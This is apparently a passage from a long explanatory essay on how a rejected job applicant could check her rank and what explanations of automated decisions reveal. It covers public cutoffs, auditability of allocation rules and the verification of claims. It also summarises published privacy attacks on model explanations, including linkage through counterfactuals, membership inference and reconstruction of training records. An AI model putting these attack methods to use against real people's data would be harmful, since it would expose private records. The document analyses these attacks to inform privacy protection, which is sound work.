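The EU's Pay Transparency Directive has a different solution for small groups. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, workers have a right to know the average pay, by sex, of people doing the same or equally valuable work. But if the answer would reveal an identifiable colleague's pay, member states can restrict access to workers' representatives, the labour inspectorate or an equality body. The representatives or equality body must then advise the worker on a possible claim without disclosing what individual colleagues earn. If a similar rule with Germany's minimum of six applied to Rana's firm, the group of five winners would be too small, and someone else would have to examine their marks for her.

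## Whether a rank can be checked without the other candidates' records

Whether anyone has to examine the winners' marks depends on what went wrong. Rana can catch some errors by checking her own marks, but not a typing error in a rival's file. The four views therefore disagree partly about how many errors each kind of disclosure would reveal.

### Five errors that could cost Rana the place

Suppose that one of these things happened:

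- Rana's marks were really 72, 80 and 60, which make 72.0, but the firm recorded a score of 71.0.
- The firm correctly recorded a score of 72.0 for Rana, but gave the fifth place to the candidate with 71.4.
- Rana scored 71.0 and should have come fifth, but the firm gave the fifth place to a manager's nephew who had scored 65.0.
- The firm typed 76 for the fifth candidate's experience instead of 74, which wrongly put that candidate ahead of Rana.
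- The firm scaled each kind of mark by its spread across the forty applicants, and a typing error in the thirtieth-place applicant's file changed everyone's score.

The table shows which errors Rana could find. "Own data" includes her test paper and the formula, the coded list gives everyone's total score and result without names, and the full records include the documents behind the marks.

| What the firm did | Own data | Own data and cutoff | Coded list of scores | Full records | Closed review |
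|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added up Rana's marks wrongly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skipped Rana despite a winning score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admitted someone with a losing score | No | If the stated cutoff is true | If the list is true | Yes | Yes |
| Mistyped the fifth candidate's mark | No | No | No | Yes | If the reviewer checks the original documents |
| Mistyped a mark that affected the scaling | No | No | No | Yes | If the reviewer checks all forty files |

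The cutoff is only one number, but it adds a lot to what Rana can check. A list of total scores adds much less, because a total calculated from a wrong mark looks like any other total. A coded list of all forty applicants' separate marks would let Rana redo the scaling, and she would probably notice an experience mark of 7, but not a 60 typed in place of a 70.

The fifth candidate could spot the wrong 76 from their own data, but has every reason to keep quiet about it.

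The table also assumes that the firm used the formula it gave Rana. As in the Vienna credit case, she might need other people's data to show that the formula was false. If the real weights were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, she would still have scored 71.0, but the fifth candidate would have scored only 68.6.

### What a public cutoff can prove

Economists who study school and college admissions have shown that one cutoff per college can summarise where thousands of students go. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) sets out Azevedo and Leshno's 2016 framework, in which an assignment is stable if every student goes to their favourite among the colleges whose cutoffs they meet. Azevedo and Leshno proved that an assignment is stable exactly when its cutoffs "clear the market", meaning that the number of students who want each college at those cutoffs equals its number of places.

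For Rana's firm, which has one set of places that everyone wants, the condition is:

number of applicants scoring at least the cutoff = 5

A cutoff of 71.4 lets in the required five people, while 71.0 would let in six and 72.5 would let in four. Rana can confirm that her score is below 71.4, but she can't count how many others reached it.

A dishonest firm could take advantage of this. Suppose the nephew won a place with 65.0, which makes 65.0 the true cutoff. If the firm announced that number, Rana, who scored 71.0, would see that it had skipped her. But if the firm announced 72.5, the score of the candidate in fourth place, nothing would look wrong to her.

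In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan distinguish a student's doubt about whether the authority worked out their place correctly from doubt about whether it used the promised procedure at all. Public cutoffs can settle the first doubt. So can a procedure that asks students to name one school at a time, because they learn something from each answer. An authority needs both to settle the second. According to Hakimov's summary of the work, a corrupt organiser then cannot switch procedures or give out false information without students detecting it.

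Publishing the cutoff matters because a firm that wrote to each applicant privately could give everyone a different figure. If the firm publishes 72.5, the nephew can detect the fraud because he got in with a lower score, but he is also the person who gained from it. Rana needs either his help or a trustworthy count of the people who reached 72.5.

Hakimov and Raghavan also tested their solutions in a laboratory. They ran a common school admissions procedure in several ways and measured whether participants could use the feedback to verify their own places. The results strongly supported both solutions. Rana's task should be easier than verifying a place among several schools, since she only has to compare her score with one cutoff, but the comparison won't help her if the firm's figure is false.

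### Hiding the last winner's score

*A Continuum Model of Stable Matching With Finite Capacities* (2022) explains that students in Azevedo and Leshno's model form a continuous population, so no individual affects the cutoff. In a pool of forty, however, the cutoff is the fifth-ranked candidate's exact score.

The firm could round the figure up:

| Published cutoff | Possible scores for the last winner | Wrongly rejected scores it would hide |
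|---|---|---|
| 71.4 (exact) | 1 | None |
| 72 (next whole number) | 10, from 71.1 to 72.0 | 71.5 to 71.9 |
| 75 (next multiple of five) | 50, from 70.1 to 75.0 | 71.5 to 74.9 |

Someone wrongly rejected with a score of 73.0 would notice the mistake if the firm published a cutoff of 72, but not if it rounded the cutoff up to 75. If the firm rounded down to 71, Rana would think her 71.0 had earned a place and would complain about a correct ranking.

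A better option than rounding is to publish another cutoff that produces the same result. *A Continuum Model of Stable Matching With Finite Capacities* notes that several market-clearing cutoffs can correspond to the same assignment. At Rana's firm, 71.1, 71.2, 71.3 and 71.4 all separate the same five winners from everyone else. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) likewise finds two natural thresholds for any allocation, and treats publishing thresholds as a natural way to let people audit it.

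The firm could therefore publish 71.1, just above the best losing score. Rana could confirm that she fell short, and an applicant whom the firm had skipped despite a score of 72.0 could see that something was wrong. But this figure exposes Rana's score instead of the fifth candidate's, because anyone who knows how the firm chose it can subtract 0.1. Exposing her score is easier to defend if she has asked for an explanation than if the firm posts the figure before anyone asks. Publishing the midpoint, 71.2, would not protect the fifth candidate from Rana, because she knows that she came sixth with 71.0 and could work out that the fifth candidate scored 71.4.

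The firm could also round every score to a whole number before ranking people. The fifth candidate, Rana and the next three applicants would then all score 71, and the firm could draw lots for the last place. The cutoff would no longer single anyone out. A lottery is defensible when only a few tenths of a point separate people, since marking is rarely that precise. But the fifth candidate would go from a certain place to a one-in-five chance, and everyone would have to trust the draw.

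Results are harder to check when some places are reserved. Hu and Zhang, in *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions*, study systems that publish cutoffs so that students can check how schools filled reserved seats. Their test is that each student can confirm both their school and their type of seat from their own score and the cutoffs. They show that if a procedure meets this test, rewards honest reporting and never gives students a seat they like less than having no seat, it must essentially be deferred acceptance (described below) with one of two rules for filling seats.

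If Rana's firm reserved one place for a disabled applicant and published a cutoff for it, that cutoff would be the successful applicant's exact score. Anyone who knew who held the place would learn that the person was disabled and what they had scored. The cutoff would still not show whether the person was eligible.

### How many applicants would have to compare notes

Applicants could also show each other their own results. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) measures how many of them would need to do so to detect a mistake. In the paper, a deviation is any outcome other than the one the rules prescribe. A group detects a deviation if its members' own information and results prove that the rules could not have produced the outcome, whatever everyone else submitted. The auditability index is the smallest number such that, for every deviation,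 some group of at most that size can detect it. If the index is low, applicants can prove a mistake while revealing little.

When one employer gives five places to the five highest scorers, the index is two. If the wrong five people won, at least one of the top five lost and at least one person outside the top five won, and those two can expose the error by comparing scores. Rana's 71.0 and the nephew's 65.0 would prove that the firm broke its own rule, without anyone else having to reveal anything. Grigoryan and Möller make the same point about lawsuits, where an index of two means that disclosing two people's reports could settle the case.

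But Rana doesn't know which winner to ask. If she worked through all five, she might see four scores that rightly beat hers before reaching the nephew's. A reviewer could search privately and release only the two scores that proved the error.

With several schools, the answer depends heavily on the admissions procedure. Grigoryan and Möller compare three in *Auditability in School Choice*. Two applicants' information is always enough to prove a deviation from serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order, or from immediate acceptance, in which each school's offers are final as soon as it makes them. Under deferred acceptance, schools hold their best applicants provisionally and reject the rest, who then apply elsewhere and may displace someone. Proving a deviation from this procedure can take every applicant's information.

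For example, three schools, North, South and West, might each have one place. Mia prefers North to South, Leo prefers South to North, and Sam prefers West. North ranks Leo first, Sam second and Mia last, while South ranks Mia first, Sam second and Leo last. Because the children apply to different schools, deferred acceptance should give all three their first choice.

Suppose the organiser sends Mia to South and Leo to North instead. They talk and find that they would both like to swap. But this outcome would have been correct if Sam had applied to North first. Sam would have displaced Mia from North, Mia would have displaced Leo from South, and Leo would then have displaced Sam from North, leaving Sam at West. Without Sam's list, Mia and Leo can't prove that anything went wrong. In a large city, any other child might have started such a chain.

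Cutoffs don't help Mia and Leo detect the organiser's switch. After it, North's cutoff is Leo's score there and South's is Mia's, so each child falls short at the school they prefer. Both outcomes are stable, and the children can't tell from the cutoffs which one the promised procedure would have produced. Grigoryan and Möller found that the worst case is just as bad even if the organiser publishes the cutoffs, the full allocation and everyone's preferences. Rana's case is simpler because only one ranking by score is correct.

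The index also shows why checking random files is a weak form of closed review. If an auditor sees a fraction p of the files and two particular files are needed to prove a deviation, the chance of seeing both is about p². An official who opened twenty of the forty files at Rana's firm would have a chance of:

20/40 × 19/39 = 0.24

An official who started with the people just above and below the cutoff would usually do better.

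Grigoryan and Möller cite real failures, both dishonest and accidental. Chicago's inspector general audited more than 18,200 admissions to public elementary schools for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals didn't know the rules, some had favoured staff members' children, and other failures may have been paperwork errors. In Boston in 2020, a mistake kept many students from applying to the city's selective exam schools. A student's tutor discovered it, not the district's internal audit. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*, Marian looked to participants to make New York City's school admission lottery more transparent, and observed that organisations have little incentive to explain their own procedures.

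### When the scores themselves are wrong

All of these results assume the recorded scores are true. If the firm enters a false 76 for the fifth candidate's experience and then ranks everyone correctly by the recorded scores, it has not deviated from its rule in Grigoryan and Möller's sense, and all forty applicants could pool their recorded scores without finding the error.

Some wrong scores are deliberate. New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, used to be marked locally. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found that local marking led to systematic manipulation of scores just below important pass marks. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. Anyone who checked those students' recorded scores against the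 pass mark would have found that they had passed. In a contest like Rana's, an undeserved pass would also take a place from another candidate, which did not happen in New York.

Someone therefore has to check the facts behind the scores, but perhaps not for every applicant. Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (*Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, 2026) worked out which claims a school needs to verify when applicants report facts such as an address or family income. Authorities in England have withdrawn school offers after finding false addresses, and false income claims in Ahmedabad led to the cancellation of admissions reserved for poorer families.

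Bansal and colleagues call a claim pivotal if its truth could change who gets a place, given some possible result for the other unchecked claims. Suppose a school has two places, and a lottery has ranked three applicants first, second and third. The first applicant claims a modest priority, and the third claims a stronger one. The first applicant gets a place whether or not their claim is true, so the school can leave it unchecked. The third applicant gets a place only if their claim is true, so the school has to check it.

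The same reasoning can limit how many of the winners' files a reviewer opens for Rana. A mistake in a winner's experience mark matters to her only if the correct mark would put that person below 71.0:

| Winner | Recorded score | Smallest overstatement of experience that would put Rana ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0 | 34 marks |
| B | 77.6 | 23 marks |
| C | 75.5 | 16 marks |
| D | 72.5 | 6 marks |
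| E | 71.4 | 2 marks |

If an examiner was slightly generous, only D's and E's files are likely to matter. But typing errors can be much larger. If someone typed B's mark of 28 as 82, the error would be 54 marks, so a cautious reviewer would check all five files, but no others.

Bansal and colleagues reach a similar limit for a single school with a fixed set of applicants. If all the unchecked claims are true and the school checks the strongest first, it needs no more checks than it has places. In their main simulation, which covered many schools, selective checking produced the same assignment as verifying every claim in advance, with 76.3% fewer checks.

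Their method assumes that a check always reveals the truth. When there are several schools, it also has to follow the whole admissions process, not only check the final winners, because a false claim can displace someone even if the person who made it ends up without a place. Rana's firm selects people only once, so the winners' files are enough unless the firm scales marks against the pool.

### Explaining a rank with Shapley values

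Researchers have also adapted feature attribution to rankings, often using the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. To explain a score, the method starts with a baseline record and replaces its values one at a time with the person's own. Each input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every possible order of replacement.

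*RankSHAP* (2024) points out that this does not work directly for a ranking, because the output is an order and the method needs a single number. Someone has to choose that number first, and the choice can change the explanation. If Rana's firm uses the score as that number and takes the fifth candidate as the baseline, the values are again −2.0 for the test, +1.2 for experience and +0.4 for the reference.

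Now suppose the number is 1 if a record reaches 71.4 and 0 if it doesn't. The fifth candidate's record starts at 1. Replacing the experience mark with Rana's raises the score to 72.6, and replacing the reference mark raises it to 73.0. Replacing the test mark then lowers it to 71.0, so the number falls to 0. In all six possible orders, the number falls when the test mark is replaced, so the test mark gets −1 and the other two get 0.

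The second explanation protects the fifth candidate better, since Rana cannot use it to calculate the four-mark gap on the test. But it also hides that Rana did better on experience and references. Neither explanation would reveal the mistyped 76. With the correct mark of 74, the score-based values would be −2.0, +1.8 and +0.4, which add up to a lead of 0.2 for Rana, so the method would have accurately explained a ranking that was itself wrong.

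*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) cites ShaRP, a 2024 framework for measuring how much each feature matters in a ranking. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) tested Shapley values on several datasets whose relevant features were known. For some of these datasets, even exact Shapley values could easily mislead people into thinking that an irrelevant feature was important.

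These methods may be more useful to someone who can see the whole pool. *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (2023) used them to study groups that its algorithms had picked out in ranked data. In a ranking of students, the final grade had the largest influence, while the father's education showed no clear pattern. A regulator could use this kind of analysis to investigate whether Rana's firm favoured men, but would have to interpret the results carefully. The paper's Shapley values came from a separate model trained on the ranked data, and if such a model imitates the firm's ranking badly, the explanation will be wrong.

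## How much explanations reveal about the people a model learned from

Suppose again that Rana's firm fitted its weights to the records of two thousand former trainees. How much Rana can learn about these people depends mainly on whether the firm's program shows her a real person's record or figures it calculated.

### Building an answer from someone else's record

Babaei and Wang compare several programs that generate counterfactuals. NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) searches the training records that led to the other result for the one closest to the asker's. It then copies that person's values into the asker's record, a few at a time, until the result changes. One version of DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches with a k-d tree, an index for finding nearby records, and returns the whole record it finds.

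Gradient methods adjust the asker's own values step by step in whatever direction moves the score towards the wanted result, without copying anyone else's. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which later papers call SCFE, works this way, and so does another version of DiCE.

Suppose the closest successful former trainee had marks of 75, 77 and 58, which make 72.2. Rana, with 70, 80 and 60, needs more than 71.4. The three approaches would give her different answers:

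| Method | Marks in the answer | Former trainee's marks revealed |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE with a k-d tree | 75, 77, 58 | All three |
| NICE | 75, 80, 60 | Test mark |
| Gradient method | 71, 80, 60 | None |

NICE can stop after copying the test mark, because that alone raises Rana's score to 73.5. If she knows that NICE copies marks from a real person, she also knows that the 75 is that person's test mark, because it is the only mark that differs from her own.

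Developers have good reasons to use real records. *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) explains that searching for a real person is faster than inventing one and produces more plausible answers. For example, Wachter and colleagues' program once suggested a grade average of 8.4, which no real student would have had.

### How Lisa identifies Fiona

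Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, gave the name explanation linkage attack to linkage that starts from a counterfactual copied from a real person. In their example, a lender refuses credit to Lisa and uses the nearest accepted person, Fiona, to explain why:

| | Age | Sex | City | Salary | Relationship status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
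| Lisa | 21 | F | Brussels | $50,000 | Single | Refused |
| Fiona | 24 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Accepted |

The lender tells Lisa that she would have received credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa applies these changes to her own details and gets the profile of a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. The training data contains ten people, and only Fiona is a 24-year-old woman from Antwerp. If Lisa knows who is in the data, she now knows Fiona's salary. She also knows that Fiona is single, because Lisa is single and the explanation didn't list relationship status as a difference.

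This last step works only if the lender describes every difference between the two women. Suppose it used NICE and found that copying Fiona's salary was enough to change the decision. Lisa would hear only that she needed to earn $10,000 more. She couldn't tell where the other person lived, and a salary of $60,000 fits many people.

The attack also assumes that Lisa can find out the age, sex and city of everyone in the data. Goethals suggests that an attacker could get these from a public voter list. But a voter list doesn't show who borrowed from a particular lender, and a real city the size of Antwerp has thousands of 24-year-old women. An attacker could more easily identify the former trainees of Rana's firm, because many of them probably name the firm on their online CVs.

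Goethals measured how many people in several research datasets had a unique combination of quasi-identifiers:

| Dataset | People | Quasi-identifiers | Unique combination | Combination shared by fewer than ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | 5 | 3.2% | 15.4% |
| Heart patients | 303 | 2 | 4.6% | 79.5% |
| Hospital patients | 8,160 | 5 | 6.3% | 37.1% |
| Informs (income) | 5,000 | 5 | 76.2% | 100% |
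| German credit | 1,000 | 8 | 83.7% | 100% |

The size of the dataset explains only part of this. The hospital and Informs datasets have the same number of quasi-identifiers, but the hospital dataset gives people's age groups, while Informs gives their month and year of birth. The heart dataset is tiny, yet few of its patients are unique because Goethals treated only age and sex as public, though a patient's neighbour would know more. The figures count people who are unique within the dataset, so they apply to an attacker who knows who is in it.

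### How often an answer matches a real person

Babaei and Wang counted how many people in the training data had exactly the same values as each counterfactual. They used four datasets: COMPAS, which predicts reoffending; HELOC, about applicants for credit secured on their homes; Adult; and ACS income, a larger and newer version of Adult. The average number of matches per counterfactual was:

| Dataset | NICE | DiCE with a k-d tree | DiCE with gradients | SCFE |
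|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3.02 | 3.45 | 0.001 | 0 |
| HELOC | Almost 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | 0.76 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| ACS income | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |

An average above 1 means that several people often share the same values. COMPAS describes each person with only eight facts, so many of its records are identical. If three people have identical records, an attacker can't tell which of them the program used but still learns their private facts, because all three share them. People are safer only if others share their public facts but differ in the private ones.

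The near-zero figure for NICE on HELOC understates what NICE discloses, because it counts only exact matches. HELOC has 23 facts about each person, and NICE usually stops before it has copied them all. The result is a mixture of two people that matches neither, as with Rana's 75, 80 and 60. But every value that NICE changed still came from one real borrower.

The 0.81 for the k-d tree on HELOC is odd, because that method should return a real record every time. The matching test may have missed some. Even so, the k-d tree returned real people's records far more often than the gradient methods, which almost never did.

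### Explanations that name influential records

Some explanations show training records openly. An influence function estimates how much each training record pushed the model towards a particular decision. A lender might use these estimates to show Lisa a list of the past customers whose records counted most against her.

Some explanations list the training records that most influenced a result. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that a training record often appears in the explanation of its own result. An attacker who suspects that Fiona's record is in a lender's training data can therefore submit her details as if she were applying. If the explanation lists an identical record, hers is almost certainly in the data.

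Shokri and colleagues then tried to recover entire training sets. Random queries soon stopped producing new records, because a few unusual records influenced decisions almost everywhere. Many of these were mislabelled and lay near the border between one decision and another. The researchers therefore wrote a program that searched for inputs on which the records already recovered had little influence. On data with many features, it recovered almost everyone's record. On data with fewer features, they submitted each recovered record as a new query to find others, which still exposed a large part of the training set.

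Minorities faced a high risk of exposure in these experiments because unusual records have more influence on a model. The only customer from a small community may appear in explanations often, while a customer whose circumstances resemble thousands of others' may never appear, because that record adds little to what the model has learned.

### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference can expose people even if an explanation contains nobody's record. The attacker already has a person's details and only wants to know whether the model learned from them.

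These attacks work because models often fit the people they learned from better than other people. Training adjusts the model to get those people's results right, which tends to push the boundary between acceptance and refusal away from them. Someone in the training data may therefore be slightly further from the boundary than a similar person who wasn't in it.

Shokri and colleagues looked for signs of this in feature attributions, mainly gradients, which measure how strongly the result responds to a small change in each input. Far from the boundary, small changes have little effect, so the attributions are all close to zero. Nearer the boundary, they vary more. Their attack adds up the squared differences between the attributions and their average. For example, attributions of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give 0.02, whereas 2, −1 and −1 give 6. A low total suggests that the person was in the training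 data.

This attack would fail against Rana's firm. Its formula adds 0.5 for each extra test point, whether or not the person was once a trainee, so the gradients are always 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A formula with three weights also can't memorise much about two thousand people. In experiments with artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found no link between membership and the variation in attributions when each record had few features. A link appeared as they added features, then weakened once there were so many that the model failed to learn properly.

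### Measuring the distance to a counterfactual

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attack that uses counterfactuals to guess whether a person was in the training data. A counterfactual lies just across the model's decision boundary, so its distance from a person's record shows roughly how far that record is from the boundary. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that the person was in the training data if this distance is above a certain threshold.

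Some people are far from the boundary whether or not the model learned from them, such as a loan applicant with no income at all. A better attack allows for this by calculating a likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr(distance, if the person was in the training data) / Pr(distance, if the person was not)

To estimate the ratio's denominator, the attacker trains several shadow models, which imitate the real one but learn from other people in the same population, and generates a counterfactual from each for the same person. Suppose the distances from the person to these counterfactuals are usually about 1.0 and exceed 1.4 only 5% of the time. If the attacker sets the cutoff at 1.4 and the real model's counterfactual is 1.6 away, the attacker guesses that the real model learned from this person. This cutoff gives the wrong answer for about 5% of the people the real model did not learn from. Estimating the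 numerator would require training new models for every person under attack, so Pawelczyk and colleagues left it out of the practical version.

Their attacker sees only one counterfactual per person, as a real applicant might. But it knows exactly how the lender built its model and its explanations, and can obtain thousands of similar records to train the shadow models. Few rejected applicants could get both the knowledge and the records, though a data broker might.

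Researchers often measure such attacks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random person from the training data than to a random outsider. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. For models trained on 5,000 people each, the likelihood ratio attack scored an AUC of 0.50 to 0.51 on Adult, about 0.50 on hospital patients with diabetes, and between 0.50 and 0.68 on HELOC, depending on how the program generated counterfactuals.

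The best result, 0.679, came from a program that uses a generative model to make its counterfactuals realistic. The attack worked on this program only after Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the rule and treated people unusually close to their counterfactuals as members of the training data. They suggested this was because generative models tend to produce records that resemble the people they learned from. An attacker could discover the need to reverse the rule by practising on the shadow models, but would first have to find out which program the lender uses.

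An average over everyone can hide a few people whom the attack identifies with confidence, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also reported how many members it found while wrongly flagging only 1% of outsiders. The best attack on HELOC found 5.1%. Whether this is alarming depends on whom the attacker tests:

| People tested | Members found | Outsiders wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
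| 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders | 51 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000 members and 99,000 outsiders | 51 | 990 | 5% |

Experiments usually resemble the first row, because researchers test equal numbers of members and outsiders. Someone who tested every adult in a city would be closer to the second row and would learn little from a flag. A flag would be more informative to someone who already had good reason to think a neighbour had borrowed from the lender.

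Pawelczyk and colleagues also used artificial data to find out when the attack becomes dangerous. It grew stronger as they described each person with more features. Using a larger model made it much stronger with 150 features but made no difference with 50. The three real datasets all had fewer than 50 features.

### An attack that needs only other people's explanations

A lender could hinder these attacks by limiting how many explanations each person can request. Babaei and Wang tested an attacker who requests none and has only counterfactuals that other people received, plus 500 records from the same population for comparison.

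The idea comes from attacks on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. If a program learned from Fiona, its output may cluster around her. Suppose the attacker mixes equal numbers of counterfactuals and comparison records, then looks at the twenty closest to Fiona's. If fifteen are counterfactuals and five are comparison records, the ratio of three to one suggests that she was in the training data. Babaei and Wang combined six kinds of attack, including this one, because no single kind worked best everywhere. The combined attack achieved these AUCs:

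| Dataset | People | NICE | DiCE with a k-d tree | DiCE with gradients | SCFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
| HELOC | 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.514 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| ACS income | 199,665 | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

Only COMPAS shows a clear effect. On Adult and ACS income, the attack was barely better than guessing, even with up to 10,000 counterfactuals.

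Babaei and Wang conclude that counterfactuals built from real records are more vulnerable and that attacks on gradient methods do little better than chance. But the highest figure in the table, 0.694, is for SCFE, a gradient method that never reproduced a training record.

This may be because they excluded from the outsiders anyone whose record matched one in the training data. Many COMPAS records are identical, so this would have left mostly people with unusual records as outsiders, while the members included people with common ones. An attack could then do well by guessing that anyone with a common record was a member. SCFE's counterfactuals would help with this, because on COMPAS they were almost unchanged copies of the askers' own records, so they showed which records were common. If this is right, some of the 0.694 comes from the design of the test and not from anything the model learned.

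An overall AUC near 0.5 can also mislead, because an explanation method can expose some people completely while revealing nothing about most of the others. For the k-d tree on Adult, the combined attack's AUC was only 0.509, but one of its components, which looks for people close to a released counterfactual, found 8.2% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders. The members it found were presumably people whose own records the program had given out.

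Babaei and Wang also report that their attack beat the distance attack in nearly every setting. This comparison is doubtful. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that a large distance suggests membership, but their printed algorithm swaps the two labels, and Babaei and Wang describe the printed version. On HELOC, the distance attack's AUCs were between 0.471 and 0.482. Reversing every guess would raise these to between 0.518 and 0.529, beating the new attack for three of the four methods. Either way, both attacks were weak on HELOC.

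### Explanations that expose the people who asked for them

A collection of explanations can endanger the people who asked for them more than the people in the training data. SCFE changes each record so little that its COMPAS counterfactuals closely approximate the records of the people who asked. Feature attributions can be just as revealing. Rana's report divides her score into 35, 24 and 12 points. Another applicant who sees the report and knows the weights can divide these by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to recover Rana's marks of 70, 80 and 60.

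The other applicant can get the weights from their own report by dividing each contribution by the mark behind it. More complicated models take more work. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes an attack in which the attacker requests explanations for records they choose and learns to work out the data behind an explanation. The attacker then uses this method on a report that someone else has shared or that has leaked. Limiting how many explanations each person can request doesn't protect a report that has already left the firm.

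### Two studies that found larger leaks

Two studies from early 2026 seem to contradict the modest results on Adult and ACS income, but they tested very different data.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) attacked fifteen explanation methods on three standard collections of images. Their attacker sees only the explanation, such as a map of the parts of an image that mattered most. They measured the share of training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand images from outside the training set. Guessing would identify 0.1%. On a collection of road signs, the share ranged from less than 1% for two methods to 80.8% for Anchors, which looks for features that are enough to keep the result the same.

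Three choices in the experiment helped the attacker:

- The attacker practised on members and outsiders from different sources. When both came from the same source, the attack found at most 0.52% of members across the seven methods they tried this way.
- The attacker's practice images included some that the real model had learned from. With separate practice images, the result for LIME, a widely used attribution method, fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, although a few other methods leaked slightly more.
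- The researchers ran each attack twenty times with different random starting points and reported the best run.

The first choice matters most because an attacker who practises on images from two sources may learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognising what the model has seen. Ben Hmida and colleagues argue that a defender should prepare for the strongest attack, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but their figures don't show how likely a rejected applicant is to identify a lender's past customers. Images also contain thousands of values, while lenders and employers typically use a few dozen facts about each person. Even so, the less favourable test also found a leak, since 0.52% is five times what guessing would achieve.

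*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker who has NICE counterfactuals with one who has only the model's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues consider this the right kind of comparison, because a model can leak information without explaining anything. The important question is how much the explanation adds to that leak.

One of the two datasets consisted of brain signals that show whether a person's eyes are open. With counterfactuals, the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. But its precision, the share of flagged records that were in the training data, rose only from 70% to 71%, so an individual flag was hardly more reliable. A precision of 71% is also impressive only if far fewer than 71% of the tested records were in the training data.

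With the other dataset, the model used 529 Wi-Fi measurements to predict which building someone was in, and counterfactuals generally helped the attacker there too. Neither dataset involves a decision about a person, and each record in the first describes a moment of brain activity rather than a person. The study shows that counterfactuals can add to a leak, but not how much they would add for job applicants or borrowers.

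Refusing to give explanations is not enough to protect a model's training data if people can query the model freely. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who train their own copy of a model from its predictions and then generate explanations from the copy. This takes more effort than reading an official explanation, and the results depend on how good the copy is.

### Who is most exposed

People in small datasets are at greater risk from linkage, because an attacker can more easily find out who is included and few others share the same details. The evidence that small datasets also increase the risk of membership inference is weaker. COMPAS was the smallest of Babaei and Wang's datasets and leaked the most, but it also differed from the others in its features and in how many records were identical. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained their Adult model on only 5,000 people, not many more than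 the roughly 3,700 in the COMPAS training set, and their attack did no better than chance. A small dataset seems most dangerous when the model is also complex enough to memorise it.

Both kinds of attack put unusual people at risk, and answering with the nearest real record adds another danger. The program picks someone similar to the person asking, so it tends to reveal people to those who resemble them. If only one former trainee of Rana's firm came from a small rural college, the program is likely to pick that trainee whenever it rejects another applicant from the same college. Those applicants are also the most likely to know who the trainee is.

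The privacy of most of the two thousand former trainees depends more on the program's design than on an attacker's skill. If the firm calculates "one more test point" from its three-weight formula, Rana can learn almost nothing about any of them, even with expert help. If it instead sends her the nearest trainee's record, she can read that person's marks without shadow models or statistics, and may find their name in an online CV.

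## Whether privacy protection leaves an explanation worth having

A firm may still prefer to explain decisions with real people's records, because they give realistic answers quickly. Before disclosing a record, it can replace exact values with ranges, add random noise or invent a similar person. These changes make people harder to identify, but the altered explanation may no longer help a rejected applicant such as Rana find an error. It may also fail to meet the Court of Justice's requirement in CK's case that an explanation describe the procedure "actually applied" to the person.

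### Widening a record until several people fit it

K-anonymity requires each released record to match at least k people on its quasi-identifiers. Suppose Rana's firm wants to show her the fifth candidate's record of 74, 76 and 58, but knows that the candidate has told people the first two marks. The firm replaces the test mark with 70–75 and the experience mark with 75–80. The record now also fits Rana and the fourth-placed candidate, who got 70 and 77.

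The six test marks and six experience marks in the ranges make 36 combinations. With a reference mark of 58, only 15 of these reach the cutoff of 71.4. Someone with 70 for the test and 75 for experience would score 69.1 and get no place, so the record no longer reliably shows which marks would have succeeded.

The ranges also protect the fifth candidate less than they appear to. If Rana knows the cutoff and that this is the last winner's record, she can subtract the reference's 11.6 points from the cutoff. The other two marks must then contribute 59.8 points, and 74 and 76 are the only marks within the ranges that do. If the firm also gave the reference mark as a range of 55–60, seven combinations would be possible.

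Goethals and colleagues automated this kind of widening in an algorithm called CF-K. It starts from a real record that NICE has selected and then works as follows:

1. It picks at random one of the 20 most similar people who got the wanted result, and widens the quasi-identifiers to cover both people.
2. It repeats this until at least k people fit.
3. It tries adding or removing single values, and keeps a change if at least k people still fit and the explanation improves.

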